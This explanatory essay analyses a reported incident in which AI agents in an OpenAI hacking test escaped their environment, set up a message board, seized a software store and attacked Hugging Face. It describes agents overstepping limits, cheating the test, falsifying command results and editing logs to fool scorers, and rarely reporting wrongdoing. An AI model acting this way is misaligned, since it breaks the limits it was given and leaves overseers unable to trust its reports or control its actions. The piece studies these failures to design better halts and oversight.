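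Training may make workarounds more likely. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI investigated and found that the models involved had increasingly learned during training to probe their surroundings, particularly when the tools they expected were missing or broken. In one exercise, an agent had to set a particular time on a website post, but the site didn't allow this. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward, which would have encouraged it to do something similar again.

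The hacking test had 898 tasks, of which 198 (22 per cent) have never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board they had set up. If each task counts once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. These are correlations, and harder tasks may differ in other ways, but they fit the idea that agents look for workarounds when they are stuck and have a lot of time left.

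### Requests that got no reply

The message board grew out of requests for help. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in a software store it shared with other agents: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" This was almost a pull, but nobody had the job of answering it. Other agents found such notes and began to write their own. Stuck agents can evidently answer one another's requests, but much of the help these agents later exchanged was about how to cheat on the test.

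METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened on the board in July. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, took no payment from OpenAI, but it used OpenAI's models for free and let the company redact non-public information. It found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

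A few episodes show what agents did when they got no reply. On 10 July, some agents asked for access to private datasets. A few got it, others never heard back, and several began looking for workarounds. These agents had also run into other problems, such as being rejected as bots, so it's hard to say how much the silence mattered.

In another case, an agent announced a risky plan on the board and said it would proceed unless another agent objected. It went ahead after about 40 seconds, which amounts to an "allow" default with a very short deadline. A different agent asked whether it could email the owner of a dataset, and seems to have dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as social engineering. So agents already taking part in unauthorised work could still respect a clear "no". Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that even a brief refusal may be much better than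 silence.

Researchers could test this by giving several hundred agents the same blocked task and a tool for requesting help. Some agents would get a refusal, some a message giving the expected wait, and some no reply. The researchers would count how many waited, how many moved to other work and how many tried to get the blocked result another way. Varying the wait from a minute to several hours would show whether agents, like people, become more likely to stop waiting as the delay grows.

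### Did the agents try to tell anyone?

METR also searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person to the hacking or cheating. It found between three and six, less than 0.5%, and none of them followed through. Some thought that reporting wasn't part of their task. Others, including one that noted there was no user to notify, saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. Some reported problems to the message board instead, as if it were an authority. One called on the board for urgent containment after it saw a private key in a log.

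Many of the agents stayed quiet even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another concluded that the activity was malicious and kept out of it, but didn't report it either.

The true rate of reporting could be somewhat higher. METR used a model to search the transcripts and warns that the model made mistakes. OpenAI had also selected the transcripts mainly by looking for agents that had used the board, so any of the tens of thousands of agents in these tests that raised an alarm without using the board would be missing from the sample. Even so, a company shouldn't count on agents to find a responder themselves. It has to give them a cord and tell them that reporting a problem is part of the job.

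### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity on the internal research network. Responders traced it to the hacking test, where agents were using the shared software store as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that it wasn't necessary to stop the test.

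The activity continued until it knocked out the software store late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store. OpenAI took the store offline, closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again through a different weakness, and on 11 July they began to break into Hugging Face.

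OpenAI's account of the decision on 27 June doesn't suggest that the on-call staff were overloaded. Somebody responded, looked and decided to carry on, so more responders might not have helped. OpenAI says that even on 5 and 6 July, when it was closing the weaknesses in the software store, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't recognize the significance of the agents' messages. It also says that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and it plans to clarify who can decide to pause a run. The staff may therefore have lacked clear rules for when to stop a run, or clear authority to do so.

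Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists the alert among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Another came in May, when an internal team saw an agent using the board and some forbidden internet access. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. People who run a hacking test expect to see suspicious activity, but the responders had already found that the agents were communicating with each other and moving through the network, which went well beyond the test.

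OpenAI's test also kept running by default until somebody decided to stop it, whereas a Toyota line stops at the fixed position unless somebody clears the car to move on. OpenAI has now partly reversed this default. Staff who receive an urgent alert are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company is also working on a system to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

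The new rule would probably have stopped the test in June, because the alert was real and the responders knew it. But staff who think odd behaviour is normal in a hacking test could still dismiss an accurate alert as a false alarm. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. The alert of 27 June came much earlier than that, so an early warning is only useful if the people who get it are ready to stop the run.

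### Controls the agent can't change

Halts are most reliably enforced somewhere the agent can't reach. OpenAI is adding network controls that its agents, and any service they take over, shouldn't be able to alter. It also puts separate layers around risky tests so that one failure doesn't let an agent out. Claude Code's classifier has a rule against agents changing their own permission settings, because an agent that could change them could approve its own requests.

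These controls work whether or not a responder is free, but they can fail. OpenAI's test environment restricted network access before the incident, but agents got past the restrictions through weaknesses nobody knew about. Repairs in early July closed one way out but left another open. Controls also need testing after every change, and OpenAI plans to do part of that testing with its own models.

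People can get around a control that agents can't. Claude Code's classifier should never approve sending private data outside the company, but a user can switch to another mode or run the command themselves. That is reasonable if the user has thought about it, but if the control often stops legitimate work, users will get into the habit of switching modes. A company should count how often users switch modes after a block and fix the rules that most often lead to it.

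### Tell the agent how long it will wait

An agent that gets no reply can't tell whether its request is queued or lost. The system could immediately acknowledge each pull and send an estimated wait. In the burst of 2,000 pulls, for example, the thousandth agent in the queue could get an estimate of about four hours. If the responders find one cause behind all the pulls, the system can send everyone a shorter estimate.

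The acknowledgement should also say that nobody has approved or refused the action, and that silence doesn't mean consent. The agent that waited 40 seconds for objections had set its own deadline. If the system sets the deadline and the timeout default instead, the agent doesn't make that choice.

A wrong estimate of when help will arrive may be worse than no estimate. The passenger in Wuhan whose screen said that help would arrive in five minutes eventually got out of the car alone. If estimates are often wrong, people will learn to ignore them, and agents might too if they keep records from earlier tasks. The system should give a range based on recent waits and update it when the queue changes. It should also count an acknowledged pull as unanswered until someone deals with it. Otherwise, the company could meet its response target with automatic messages.

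### Give the agent something else to do

Some agents will be less likely to look for a workaround if they have other useful work. An agent waiting for access to a customer database could write the parts of a report that don't need that data, or start another task from an approved list.

Letting a halted agent take up another ordinary task while it waits can lengthen the queue, because the agent can then pull again. An understaffed team's queue levels off only because halted agents send no new pulls. The alternative tasks should therefore be ones that rarely need help, such as checking finished work, and the agent should be able to put them down when its answer arrives.

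An agent needs an acceptable way to give up on an impossible task. Suppose a test gives one point for a solution and nothing for stopping. Even an agent that is 95 per cent sure the task is impossible then does better by continuing. If the test also gave half a point for correctly reporting an impossible task, and nothing for a wrong report, the same agent could expect about 0.48 points for reporting and at most 0.05 for continuing honestly. Cheating would still score higher on average if it had a 60 per cent chance of success, so a better scoring rule doesn't remove the need for controls.

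Reports of impossible tasks would also help staff find faulty tasks. OpenAI says it didn't intend to set the impossible task that an agent struggled with in early May. If dozens of agents had reported that task, staff could have repaired or removed it, much as a Toyota leader fixes the cause of repeated cord pulls. Some agents would presumably report hard tasks as impossible to avoid the work, so people would have to check a sample of the reports.

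### Record what the agent did next

A workaround can be hard to spot because each step often looks ordinary on its own. A failed upload is a routine error, and publishing a file may be a normal part of someone's job. A company is more likely to notice a workaround if its log links each unanswered halt to the agent's next few actions and marks any that could produce the blocked result. The log could also record when a user writes a broad allow rule soon after a series of prompts.

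The company could then work out how often halts lead to workarounds. Suppose 40 of 500 unanswered halts (8 per cent) led to workarounds, compared with 10 of 500 halts that were answered quickly (2 per cent). The difference would suggest that waiting encourages workarounds, although harder cases may also wait longer. If the rate jumped after 20 minutes, the company would know it had to reply within that time.

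The agent must not be able to change the log. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified the results of their own commands, apparently as small tests of ways to fool an automated scorer. Agents also edited logs inside their own environments, but this didn't affect the transcripts METR read, because a separate system recorded those. A company should also compare the agent's record with records from the services the agent used. If a transcript records an upload as failed but the drive has a copy of the file, somebody should find out why.

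Reading the log takes time too. METR's staff spent six days and about $400,000 worth of model time on the OpenAI transcripts, and still had to trust summaries they couldn't fully check. A short record of each halt and what followed would be much cheaper to review, but it would miss workarounds that an agent began hours later or passed to another agent.

The log should also cover people's decisions. When on-call staff let a run continue after an alert, they could write down their reason and a time to review the decision. If OpenAI's staff had set a review for the morning of 28 June, they would have had about a week to reconsider before the software store failed.
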